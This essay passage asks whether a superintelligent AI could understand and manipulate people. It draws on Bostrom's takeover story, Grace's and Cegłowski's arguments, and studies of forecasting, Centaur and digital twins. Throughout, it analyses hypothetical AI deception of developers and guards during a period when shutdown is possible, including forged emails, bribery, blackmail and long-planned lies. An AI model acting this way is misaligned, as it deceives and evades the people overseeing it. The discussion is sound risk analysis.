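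An agent that can run a separate model of a mind still has to find the right model. Yudkowsky argues that humans need empathy because good hypotheses about brains are extremely hard to find. A machine would have to find them too. Suppose it had to choose among a million equally plausible models of a person, and each observation ruled out half of those remaining. It would need about 20 observations. If its resemblance to people let it start with only a thousand models, it would need about 10. In this example, resemblance reduces the evidence the machine needs but isn't essential. But if the right model isn't among the million, no number of observations will be enough, and the machine must invent a better set of hypotheses. Yudkowsky expects that a sufficiently capable AI could do this even though a human couldn't.

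### The shared-context argument

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, gave a different reason in 2023 for thinking that resemblance matters. He thinks a goal, concept or skill affects what someone does only through the rest of their mind, which he calls its context. Another person can understand it by having a counterpart of it in a similar context, just as people can make sense of what others do with a coffee cup because the cup means much the same to each of them. He calls this "gemini modeling" because the two counterparts are like twins.

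Most people who make a promise, for example, feel some obligation to keep it, partly because they would be ashamed to break it and care what others think of them. An AI might also have an internal representation of promises, but use it only to predict what people expect. A researcher who found this representation and labelled it "promise" might wrongly conclude that the AI would feel bound by its word.

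Benson-Tilsen argues that people can know an AI only from the outside if its abilities come from sources that humans don't share. They can generalise from its behaviour, but their generalisations will tend to be shallow, and will fail when the AI starts to apply its abilities in new ways. He thinks a powerful mind would probably go through many such changes. He allows for exceptions where something else constrains behaviour, perhaps in law, negotiation or mathematical proof, and says that all of his reasoning might be wrong.

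Benson-Tilsen uses the argument to explain why people would find it hard to align an alien AI, not why such an AI would find it hard to understand people. But if people lack the AI's context, the AI also lacks theirs and can know them only from the outside. Suppose it has learned from old emails that office workers nearly always open attachments from their managers. It sends a few forged ones, the company discovers the fraud, and the staff start phoning to check before they open anything. A human colleague could have imagined how the scare would affect them, but an AI that knew only the old pattern would not expect the change it had caused.

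This would be a serious weakness in an AI trying to manipulate people on a large scale, because it would put them in situations with few precedents. But the argument applies less to the AI than to the people trying to understand it. Human minds don't redesign themselves, so an outsider's knowledge of them stays useful for longer. Benson-Tilsen also accepts that one mind can follow another through a change if it has the same underlying source of ability. People can't add an AI's sources of ability to their own brains, but an AI might be able to build a humanlike component and observe how it responds to a new situation.

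An AI may also share some human context from the start. A language model trained on human writing might acquire part of what gives a promise its meaning for people, even though its hardware is nothing like a brain. Experiments on minds that differ can partly answer how closely one mind must resemble another to predict it accurately.

### A delay or a permanent barrier?

Sotala, Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen do not claim that an alien AI could never understand people. Sotala claims only that there would be a delay. He ends the 2012 paper by suggesting that humans may have a harder time modelling digital minds than digital minds have modelling humans. For any system that has had time to learn, this is close to the capability view. Yudkowsky thinks that the human method of understanding minds requires resemblance, but that understanding in general does not. Benson-Tilsen does argue for a lasting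 obstacle, but it is one that people would face in trying to understand an alien AI.

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that empathy is the primary way people know other minds, a view discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But this allows for other ways of knowing minds, and a claim about humans doesn't settle what a machine could do.

The barrier would be permanent only if no theory of people built from the outside could ever be good enough and an AI could never build a sufficiently humanlike model to use instead. The second condition is especially hard to believe about a superintelligence. Human minds are physical systems that evolution produced without understanding them, so it would be strange if a system better at engineering than any human could never make anything similar.

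A delay could still matter a great deal, because in Bostrom's takeover story the AI most needs skill with people while its developers can still shut it down. An AI that misread people in this period might tell unconvincing lies, approach the wrong person for help or fail to notice that someone had become suspicious, which would give its developers a chance to stop it.

How long they would have depends on how the system learned. Sotala wrote before large language models and assumed that an AI might begin without an efficient model of human behaviour. A system trained on human writing may instead do much of its learning about people before it can plan anything dangerous. Developers also couldn't safely rely on a weakness found in one version, because the next might not have it.

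## The view that intelligence buys limited control over other minds

On the limits view, even a superintelligence that had learned to understand people could have trouble getting them to do what it wanted. People can refuse a request, leave the room or ask a friend for advice, and none of this takes much intelligence.

### Cats and emus

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking knows a lot about cats and can think of ways to persuade this one, but Cegłowski thought he couldn't talk an unwilling cat into the carrier even if he devoted his career to feline motivation. He chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI would also begin without a body and would have to get what it wanted by talking to people. He then replaced Hawking with Einstein, who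 could pick the cat up. But Einstein would be relying on strength rather than intelligence, and the cat might put up a good fight, so Cegłowski concluded that even an AI with a body might struggle to make people do what it wanted.

One reply is that people get cats into carriers every day. An owner can put the cat's dinner in an open carrier for two weeks and then close the door. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a similar argument. Someone with enough time can use operant conditioning, which means rewarding an animal for the behaviour they want, instead of force. An AI without a body could also hire someone over the internet to move the cat.

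This reply concedes that the owner needs more than intelligence. She succeeds because she controls the cat's food and has two weeks. If the cat has to be at the vet in ten minutes and she can use only her voice, she is no better off than Hawking. The hired helper succeeds by having hands. Human intelligence helped to produce tinned food, plastic carriers and the internet, so a superintelligence might well acquire similar means of controlling people. But an AI with only a text channel would probably need people's help to acquire them.

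MIRI's better reply for that stage is that people are easier to persuade than cats. People act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so someone who can only send text can still persuade, hire or blackmail them. An email offering $50 to carry a parcel across town would mean nothing to a cat. Cegłowski's story is therefore a poor guide to how hard people are to influence, but it is still a good counterexample to the claim that a far more capable mind can control any less capable one through any channel.

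Cegłowski also describes the "Emu War" of the 1930s, in which Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to reduce the emu population. The birds scattered and the soldiers failed. MIRI answers that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now have traps, poison and birth control. As with the lions, none of this involves changing an animal's mind, so neither example is much evidence about manipulation. But the number of attempts matters in manipulation too, because a manipulator that can learn from many failures has a much better chance than one that is shut down after its first failed lie.

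### Ants and the missing channel

Cegłowski suggests that a wide gap in intelligence might be a problem for the more capable mind. He argues that people can't "think like a cat", and that a superintelligence might be just as unable to think like a human. He particularly doubts that a sufficiently smart entity can emulate less intelligent ones "no matter how different their mental architecture". Ants are a better example than cats because they are much further from people. No human has ever bargained with an ant, and if people were as far below a superintelligence, perhaps it couldn't bargain with them either.

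In *Ant Aligned Humans*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who are devoted to ants. They spear an anteater with deep satisfaction, but when the ants later start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, they don't know what to do, or whether to do anything. Being far more intelligent than the ants and wanting to help isn't enough for them to know what ants need. Real entomologists might do better, but only because they have studied ants for a long time.

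Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that ants could do useful work for people, but people can't communicate with them well enough to hire them. She is responding to "We don't trade with ants", a common reply to the suggestion that an advanced AI might trade with humans instead of killing them. The reply implies that ants are too weak to have anything to offer. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so Grace supposes that $5 would hire them. A colony can strip a 1.5 kg carcass in about three weeks, or roughly 70 g a day, and she guesses that a small cafeteria produces about 50 g of crumbs. The ants could therefore clean its floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. But people can't tell ants what to do or that they would be paid for it, and ants may also lack the memory and lasting identity they would need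 to keep an agreement.

That obstacle won't exist between humans and AI systems, because they share a language. Grace considers the objection that an AI's concepts might be so far beyond people's that it would think communication hopeless. She replies that useful bargains need very few concepts. Even if people could tell the ants in a kitchen nothing more than "leave or die", both sides would gain.

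The size of the gap between two minds and the quality of the channel between them can vary separately:

| | Good shared channel | Little or no shared channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Small gap** | Two neighbours who speak the same language | Two prisoners in separate soundproof cells |
| **Large gap** | A parent and a three-year-old | A person and an ant |

A shared language makes more kinds of influence possible but doesn't guarantee that any of them will work. A parent can promise a three-year-old a biscuit, threaten to go home or tell her that the playground is closed, none of which would work on an ant. But the parent may still fail to get her to put her shoes on. Influence is also possible without a shared language. Grace mentions that farmers have used ants to control pests since about AD 400.

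The comparison with ants therefore gives little reason to expect limits on AI systems that learn from human language. It would apply to a superintelligence that had no language in common with people and couldn't learn one, which is hard to imagine. Grace finds the shared language mildly reassuring because it makes trade possible, but it also makes threats and lies possible.

### What an advantage in intelligence is worth

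In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace gives several reasons to expect that greater intelligence would do less than is often assumed to help an AI that can talk to people get its way ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She was writing mainly about systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, a much lower bar than superintelligence.

Grace argues that human power comes mostly from society rather than from individual intelligence. In her example, a Stone Age genius may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence in modern America can order drinks from across the world, because he benefits from other people's discoveries and from institutions such as banks that help strangers cooperate. An AI could learn many of these discoveries by reading, and she thinks it would probably be better than humans at this and at coordinating.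 But its power would also depend on the role that people gave it. The same lie works better for a bank manager than for an anonymous caller, and people could refuse to make an AI the manager, with good reason if they couldn't tell what it wanted.

Grace also doubts that intelligence overwhelms other advantages, such as money, allies and social standing. People with an IQ of 130, who are in roughly the top 2%, earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. One could reply that humans are all nearly equal in ability, so comparing them tells us little about a mind far above them. Grace answers with chess, where the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale. Under the Elo formula, the weaker player's expected score per game is then

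1 / (1 + 10^(2000/400)) = 1/100,001,

or about one win in 100,000 games.

The chess figures show that humans can differ enormously in a mental skill, and that such a difference sometimes leads to almost total dominance. But chess players start with equal armies and must answer every move, whereas someone talking to a manipulator can end the conversation. The advantage of greater intelligence seems to depend on whether the other side can refuse to engage. The earnings figures are only indirect evidence about manipulation, since many clever people don't want to be rich and few of them earn their living by controlling others.

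Even a large advantage in skill is of little use on a task with no room for improvement, or what Grace calls "headroom". Tic-tac-toe has none, because competent players already draw every game. She guesses that there is plenty in the areas that matter, but she also describes a future in which it turns out to be hard to predict or manipulate human behaviour much better than people already do. There, much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance, and brilliant AI prosecutors face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers. That balance requires people to have AI systems about as good as the ones working against them, which a guard alone with a superhuman manipulator would lack.

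Grace uses corporations as her example of more capable agents that people can live with. They pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond any individual, yet people mostly keep the resulting problems under control. She argues that the basic case for AI risk, as usually stated, would also imply that corporations will destroy the world. Its defenders can reply that corporations consist of people, who may leak documents or refuse orders. That is a good reply, but it implies that the danger depends on more than a difference in capability.

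Grace doesn't think her arguments remove the danger, and she calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. In one of her imagined futures, AI systems have no property, pay or votes, but they speak so persuasively that people might willingly hand them power at any time. People don't do so mainly because the systems' goals are widely understood.

### Wariness of harmful messages

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that humans are much less gullible than most people think, which might limit how far they can be persuaded. If listeners were usually worse off for believing what others told them, natural selection would have favoured those who stopped listening, and communication would have died out. Since humans communicate constantly, they must be fairly good at rejecting messages that would harm them. Mercier calls this ability "open vigilance".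 People check a claim against what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means them well. They will believe a stranger who tells them their shoelace is undone, but won't give the same stranger their bank details.

Mercier expects that trying to get around this vigilance by tiring or distracting people would make them harder to persuade. He thinks that human ancestors were at first open to very few messages and accepted more as they became better at evaluating them, so people who can't evaluate a message properly tend to reject it. On his account, propaganda and advertising have little success when they go against what their audience already believes or wants.

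If Mercier is right, a manipulator can't overcome people's resistance just by being more eloquent, because much of that resistance comes from how they judge its motives. But the evolutionary argument implies only that people benefit from listening to others on average. They could still occasionally make a disastrous mistake, and a manipulator may need only one mistake by the right guard. People's vigilance also evolved to deal with other humans. An AI could give honest and useful advice for five years before telling its first important lie, and by then it would show all the usual signs of a trustworthy speaker. Vigilance also helps little against a request that looks harmless, such as a forged email asking an employee to approve a routine invoice.

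### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state a testable version of the limits view. They think AI can far surpass humans at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many others, they argue, humans are already close to the limit, because most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the events themselves and is therefore "irreducible".

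A forecaster who is already close to the limit of what can be predicted would gain little from more intelligence. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70% and can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who says 60% can expect 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22. Greater intelligence could therefore improve the second forecaster's expected score by at most 0.01.

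Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They are comparing AI particularly with teams of humans, especially teams aided by simple automated tools. Both predictions concern a world with far more advanced AI than today's, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what might come after it.

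The best human forecasters still outperformed AI models in comparisons from 2025. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The models' Brier scores (lower is better) appeared better than those of the human crowd but were significantly worse than those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), superforecasters scored 0.081 in October 2025, against 0.101 for the model GPT-4.5. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could surpass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

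The gap closed sooner than that, at least on some tests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on its benchmark. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system alone, in less than 150 hours and for a couple of thousand dollars.

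These results don't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because they show parity rather than outperformance, and the Cup's human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, let alone the best teams. The questions covered only four months and included the price of crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus as well as politics. Before the Cup ended, a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are "more like exhibition results" than strict contests.

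Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises another objection to the benchmark in *Not So Fast*. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had seen, so, it argues, the top systems may also be copying the market. The company has an obvious interest in this, but the worry is reasonable for any test that shows a system the market price. Copying alone would make a system only about as good as the market.

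The results undermine the reasoning behind the prediction more than the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans' lack of speed is irrelevant in most areas. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* attributes AI's main advantage in forecasting to speed, because a model can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. For one question, a system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If such research improves forecasts, some of the human error wasn't irreducible, and people lacked the time to remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as poor calibration. If a lack of time also counts as minor, it is hard to see what result would prove them wrong.

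How much error is irreducible also depends on the question. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts sports games, where chance matters a lot, with questions about the future of AI, which someone who understood the subject perfectly might answer almost without error. Human behaviour may be partly chaotic, which would limit how well any forecaster could predict it, but the tournament results don't show where that limit is.

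A manipulator would also need to predict what a particular person would do if it sent one message rather than another, whereas most questions in the Cup are only about what will happen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

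The experiments of 2026 bear more directly on the persuasion half of the prediction, which depends heavily on the words "against their own self-interest". Narayanan and Kapoor complain that tests of AI persuasion usually require very little of people. In one study, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others had to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success in such tests doesn't show that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

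That is a fair criticism of the tests, but the restriction also excludes some of the easiest ways to influence people. An AI that paid a guard $10,000 to open a door might not be asking him to act against his own interest.

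## Whether a model must resemble the mind it predicts

The similarity and capability views also differ on how well a machine could predict a particular person. On the similarity view, accuracy should fall as the predictor and the person become less alike. On the capability view, an unlike predictor may start at a disadvantage, but enough data and capacity should make up for it. A single comparison therefore can't settle much, because a machine that predicts people worse than another person does may only need more data.

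### Stories passed between people

People differ from one another far less than they would from an alien machine, but even small differences might make prediction harder. Clinicians define autism partly by difficulties in social communication, which suggests that autistic people should understand each other especially badly. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton proposed instead that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other because they differ, which he called the "double empathy problem". If he is right, the trouble should mostly disappear when autistic people talk to each other.

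Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020), in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, tested this with a version of the game of Telephone. They arranged 72 adults in nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. A researcher read the first person in each chain a surreal story with 30 details, and each person then retold it to the next. People passed on an average of 12.4 details in the non-autistic chains and 13.0 in the autistic ones, but only 8.9 in the mixed ones.

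Most of the gap was there from the first retelling, so this result supports Milton less strongly than it appears to. In the study's regression, the first person in a mixed chain passed on about 14 details, compared with about 20 in a non-autistic chain. By the eighth person the difference was less than two. The first person in a mixed chain was always non-autistic and had heard the story from the researcher, so no autistic person had yet told it to anyone. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these first tellers may have been nervous or simplified the story for an autistic listener. There were only three of them, so they may also just have happened to have poor memories.

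The mixed chains still did worse when the researchers scored each person's recall as a percentage of what the first person in their chain had recalled. But the statistical tests treated the 72 participants as independent, when the study had closer to nine independent observations than 72. If the second person in a chain forgets that the bear met a fox, nobody further down the chain can mention the fox.

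Much the same team then ran a larger version of the experiment. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) tested 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, 154 of them autistic. Each chain had six people and passed on a factual passage as well as a fictional story, and the analysis accounted for the links between people in the same chain. The researchers had registered in advance their prediction that mixed chains would do worse.

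Mixed chains did not do worse than the others, so the 2020 finding that mattered most to the similarity view failed to replicate. For the fictional story, the results were about 8 times as likely under a statistical model that ignored the type of chain as under one that included it. For the factual passage, they were about 125 times as likely. The other 2020 finding mostly held, since autistic chains did about as well as non-autistic ones overall, although they lost details of the fictional story slightly faster. Tellers in non-autistic chains did rate their rapport about 36 points higher, on a 500-point scale, than tellers in mixed chains.

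Crompton and colleagues think that the more varied sample may have hidden an effect, because participants also differed from their neighbours in age, gender and ethnicity. They add that a one-way retelling may miss the difficulties of real conversation. Retelling is also a rather indirect test of prediction, since someone can repeat a story accurately without knowing what the teller will do next.

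Crompton and colleagues cite a few studies that test prediction more directly. Autistic observers predicted the movements of autistic people better than those of non-autistic people, and non-autistic observers showed the opposite pattern. This fits the similarity view, but they describe the research on such mismatches as single studies with fairly small samples. Results from small samples can disappear, as the chain experiments show.

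Either resemblance or familiarity could explain even a solid result of this kind. An autistic observer resembles an autistic stranger, but has probably also spent more time than most people thinking about autism. Resemblance and familiarity usually go together among humans, so they are hard to separate in experiments on humans.

### Ten million human choices

A machine can differ from people much more than any two people differ from each other. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a system that Binz, Akata and colleagues built to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model released by Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, all written out as text. The further training adjusted only a set of added parameters,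 0.15% as many as the original model has, and took about five days on one graphics processor.

The competition was a set of cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists have designed to describe how people learn and decide. One of them, the Rescorla–Wagner model, applies when someone repeatedly chooses between options that sometimes pay a reward. After each choice it updates the estimated value V of the chosen option:

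V_new = V + α(r − V),

where r is the reward and α is the speed of learning. Suppose two options both start at 0.5 and α is 0.5. A person picks the first and wins 1 point, so its value rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. A second formula turns the difference in value into a probability. With a typical setting for how consistently people follow their estimates, it gives a 65% chance that the person will pick the first option again.

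Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment and had every model predict their choices one at a time, given what the participant had done so far. They scored the models by the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual choice, the same measure used for the chess player predicting her opponent's opening. The figures below convert the average scores back into probabilities.

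| Test | Centaur | Llama without further training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A choice among three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of the training data | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments. In the task with three options, the cognitive model used settings carried over from a similar task and scored close to the 33% expected from even guessing, so it had learned almost nothing that transferred. The task wasn't entirely new to Centaur, however, because Psych-101 included tasks with more than three options.

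These results count against a strong form of the similarity view. Psychologists designed many of the cognitive models to follow the steps they think people go through, yet a network with a quite different design predicted people better. Another of the tests suggests that what a system has learned from matters most. In four economic games, Centaur took the place of participants who had to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial player whose choices had similar statistics. It was right about the people 64% of the time and about the artificial players 35% of the time, although it is presumably built more like another computer program than like a human. But the human participants had shown the same pattern, and Centaur had learned to make the choices that participants make, so it may have been copying their failure to predict artificial players rather than being unable to predict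 them itself.

### What the critics found

Some critics object that Centaur explains nothing about the mind. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, told The New York Times (2025) that prediction is "a red herring" because no theory of cognition went into building the system. Binz agreed that Centaur doesn't yet provide a new theory. This is a serious objection if the aim is to understand people, but someone who only wants to predict what a person will do next doesn't need an explanation.

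The more damaging criticism concerns how Centaur behaves when it has to generate choices by itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between predicting a person's next choice from their previous ones and generating a whole series of human-like choices. A trivial rule can predict the next choice well without being able to generate a human-like series. Suppose a person picks the first of two options 55 times, then the second 45 times. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly, but if it generates the choices itself, starting with the first option, it never switches to the second.

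Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Centaur. In one task, the better option paid off 80% of the time for 50 trials, and then the two options swapped without warning. People usually notice such a swap after several trials. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the choices of participants simulated with the Rescorla–Wagner formula. But when Centaur played the task with its own earlier choices as input, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's own choices were closer to the expected pattern.

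In one card-sorting test, participants work out an unstated rule, such as sorting by colour, and must notice when it changes. The test wasn't in Centaur's training data. A model designed for the test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and imitated them better too.

Binz and colleagues had run their own tests of this kind, with better results. In a task about exploring two options, Centaur averaged 54.1 points when playing by itself, against 52.8 for people. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but looked at how behaviour changed with the number of choices left. People explore more when they have time to profit from what they find. Centaur didn't reproduce this pattern, so it apparently reached a similar score in a different way from people.

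This matters for manipulation because a long deception requires predictions several steps ahead. Someone planning a month of messages to a guard has to judge whether the plan is sound before he replies. She has to predict his first reply, then his response to her answer, and so on, and any errors will accumulate.

Centaur may also rely on patterns that have little to do with the task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), by researchers at Zhejiang University, tested it on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. The researchers removed the instructions, leaving only a record of what participants had done, and Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. It also beat them on all four when the researchers replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J", though following that order should have ruined its predictions. When they removed everything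 except the participants' choices, it still beat the cognitive models on two tasks. Centaur did best with the original instructions, so they had some effect on its predictions. But the researchers conclude that it relies heavily on superficial cues, such as whether people tend to repeat their last response.

Simple prediction can legitimately rely on people's tendency to repeat their behavior, since that tendency is a real fact about them. But such predictions can fail when the situation changes, and Benson-Tilsen gives the same warning about any knowledge of a mind gained only from the outside.

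Other tests found that Centaur lacks some basic human limits. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues got it to recall up to 256 digits, where people commonly manage about seven. They also got it to respond in a thousandth of a second. A system with no short-term memory limit has to learn that people have one, and Centaur evidently didn't learn this from Psych-101. A human predictor wouldn't make that mistake, because she could discover the limit by trying to remember 256 digits herself. This is probably the clearest case in which resembling people gives a predictor knowledge that a machine has to learn. But this gap is also one of the easiest to fill, since psychology textbooks describe the limit.

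### Groups and individuals

Centaur has no information about a typical participant in Psych-101 beyond their choices in the experiment. Binz and colleagues say they would like to add information such as age and personality so that later versions can capture individual differences. Other researchers have tried to build a "digital twin" of a particular person, usually by giving a language model information about them and asking it to answer as they would.

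*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) built agents from interviews with 1,052 people and compared the agents' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with those of the people interviewed. The agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later (*Conditional Endorsement*, 2026). If people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent with this score gets 0.85 × 80% = 68% right, not 85%.

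Even 68% can give too favourable an impression, because many survey questions have one answer that most people choose, and a system can do fairly well on them without knowing anything about the individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 preregistered studies that compared people with digital twins built from their earlier answers to about 500 questions. One of its two measures is accuracy, which is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. Suppose equal numbers of people answer 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. A twin that answers 4 for everyone can't tell any two people apart, but it is wrong by only two-thirds of a point on average. The scale has a range of 6 points, so the twin's accuracy is 1 − 0.67/6, or about 89%.

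The second measure, correlation, reveals this weakness because it depends on whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. The average correlation in the 19 studies was only about 0.2, which means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

Predictions for whole groups are much better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error by the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted results to match the real ones. If 60% of young Poles agree with a statement and the system predicts 56%, the error is 4 percentage points. On questions held back from training, a system small enough to run on a laptop had an average error of 4.5 points. But simply assuming that each group matches its country's overall result gave an error of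 only 5.6 points, so most of the accuracy came from knowing the national result. More impressively, the system got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics.

The same study offers slight evidence for the capability view. On new questions, the general-purpose models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had errors of 3.7 and 3.3 percentage points after seeing a few examples, while the specialised system had an error of 4.7 points. Greater general ability seems to have helped most on questions that specific training didn't cover. However, the specialised system was slightly better than either model at predicting the direction of group differences.

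Errors about individuals can cancel out in a group. If a system wrongly predicts that Anna will vote and that Ben won't, its forecast of turnout is still correct. Group accuracy is therefore useful for *some influence over some people*, the weakest version of the premise, but much less useful for *reliable influence over chosen people*. A manipulator who knows that one guard in ten would open the door, but not which one, has to approach about ten guards, and nine of them may report her.

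A model may predict a person better from records of what they have done than from their survey answers. Chen, Chirra and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans*, used data from 297 people who had each judged whether 60 emails were phishing (fraudulent messages designed to steal information). The researchers gave each model a person's earlier judgements and had it predict the later ones. A fairly small language model trained on these data imitated individuals best. It beat a standard cognitive model, which predicts decisions from similar cases in memory, and GPT-3.5, a more general model without that training. The researchers concluded that GPT-3.5's general knowledge didn't always help it to model one person.

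The predictions were intended to help train people to spot fraud, but an attacker could use them to choose whom to target. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so its failure is weak evidence about current systems. But it makes sense that personal data would be more useful than general knowledge, because someone who has read every book on psychology still has to find out whether a particular employee checks the sender's address.

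### Does a model know itself best?

If resemblance helps prediction, the best predictor of a mind should be an exact copy of it. Researchers can easily test this with language models by asking a model what it would do and then seeing what it does.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict features of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might have to say, without first answering a question, whether its answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on the first model's actual behaviour and asked it the same questions about the first model. If both models learned only from examples of behaviour, the first should have had no advantage.

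GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other model was generally more capable. When Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself changed accordingly. They call this advantage "privileged access", a philosophers' term for a way of knowing one's own mind that nobody else has. They suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then report a feature of it. This would be close to how the simulation account says people understand each other, except that the model would be simulating itself.

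The advantage appeared on simple tasks, but the researchers couldn't produce it on more complex ones or on tasks too different from those in training. A later study, Song, Hu and Mahowald's *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), found no privileged access in 21 open models tested on grammar and word prediction. It compared each model's answers about a sentence, such as whether it was grammatical, with the probability the model gave that sentence. The answers matched the model's own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model.

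The two studies may not conflict, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues tested for an ability that had developed without such training. Song and colleagues' result is also stronger evidence against privileged access than against the similarity view. On the similarity view, a model nearly identical to the target should predict it nearly as well as the target predicts itself.

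Binder and colleagues' result is therefore some of the best evidence that resemblance can help a predictor, and that greater capability doesn't always make up for the lack of it. But the result is about a model predicting small details of its own output, so it doesn't show how quickly the advantage declines as two minds become less alike. No human is a copy of another, so an AI that wants to predict a guard should be compared with the guard's colleagues, who evidently find him hard to predict.

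### Build or familiarity?

The language models in these experiments are built very differently from brains, but all of them had learned from human writing. The experiments therefore test the effect of being built differently, but not the effect of being unfamiliar with people.

Centaur's results suggest how much Llama's earlier training on text contributed. Before Llama was trained on Psych-101, it gave the choices people made an average probability of 56%. Cognitive models that psychologists had designed for those experiments and fitted to their data averaged 57%. Training on Psych-101 raised Llama's average to 64% while adding very little to the network. A system that had learned only from physics experiments might have needed far more than ten million choices to do as well.

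Learning from people may also make a system more like them. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted the brain scans of 94 people doing a decision task better than Llama's did. In a second test, with five people reading sentences, the average improvement in correlation was only 0.007. These effects are small, and a match with brain scans is far from a shared architecture. But even if good prediction does require resemblance, a system may be able to acquire some of it by learning, so the requirement could offer people little protection.

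An experiment could separate the effects of build and familiarity by varying them independently. Researchers would build some networks to a standard language-model design and others with limits like the brain's, such as a short-term memory that holds about seven items. They would train half the networks of each build on human writing and the other half on an equal amount of material with no people in it, such as simulated physics and board games that programs play against themselves. All the networks would then learn from the same human choices, presented as colours and numbers so that none needed to read. The researchers would test them on new people and new tasks after a thousand, a hundred thousand and ten million choices.

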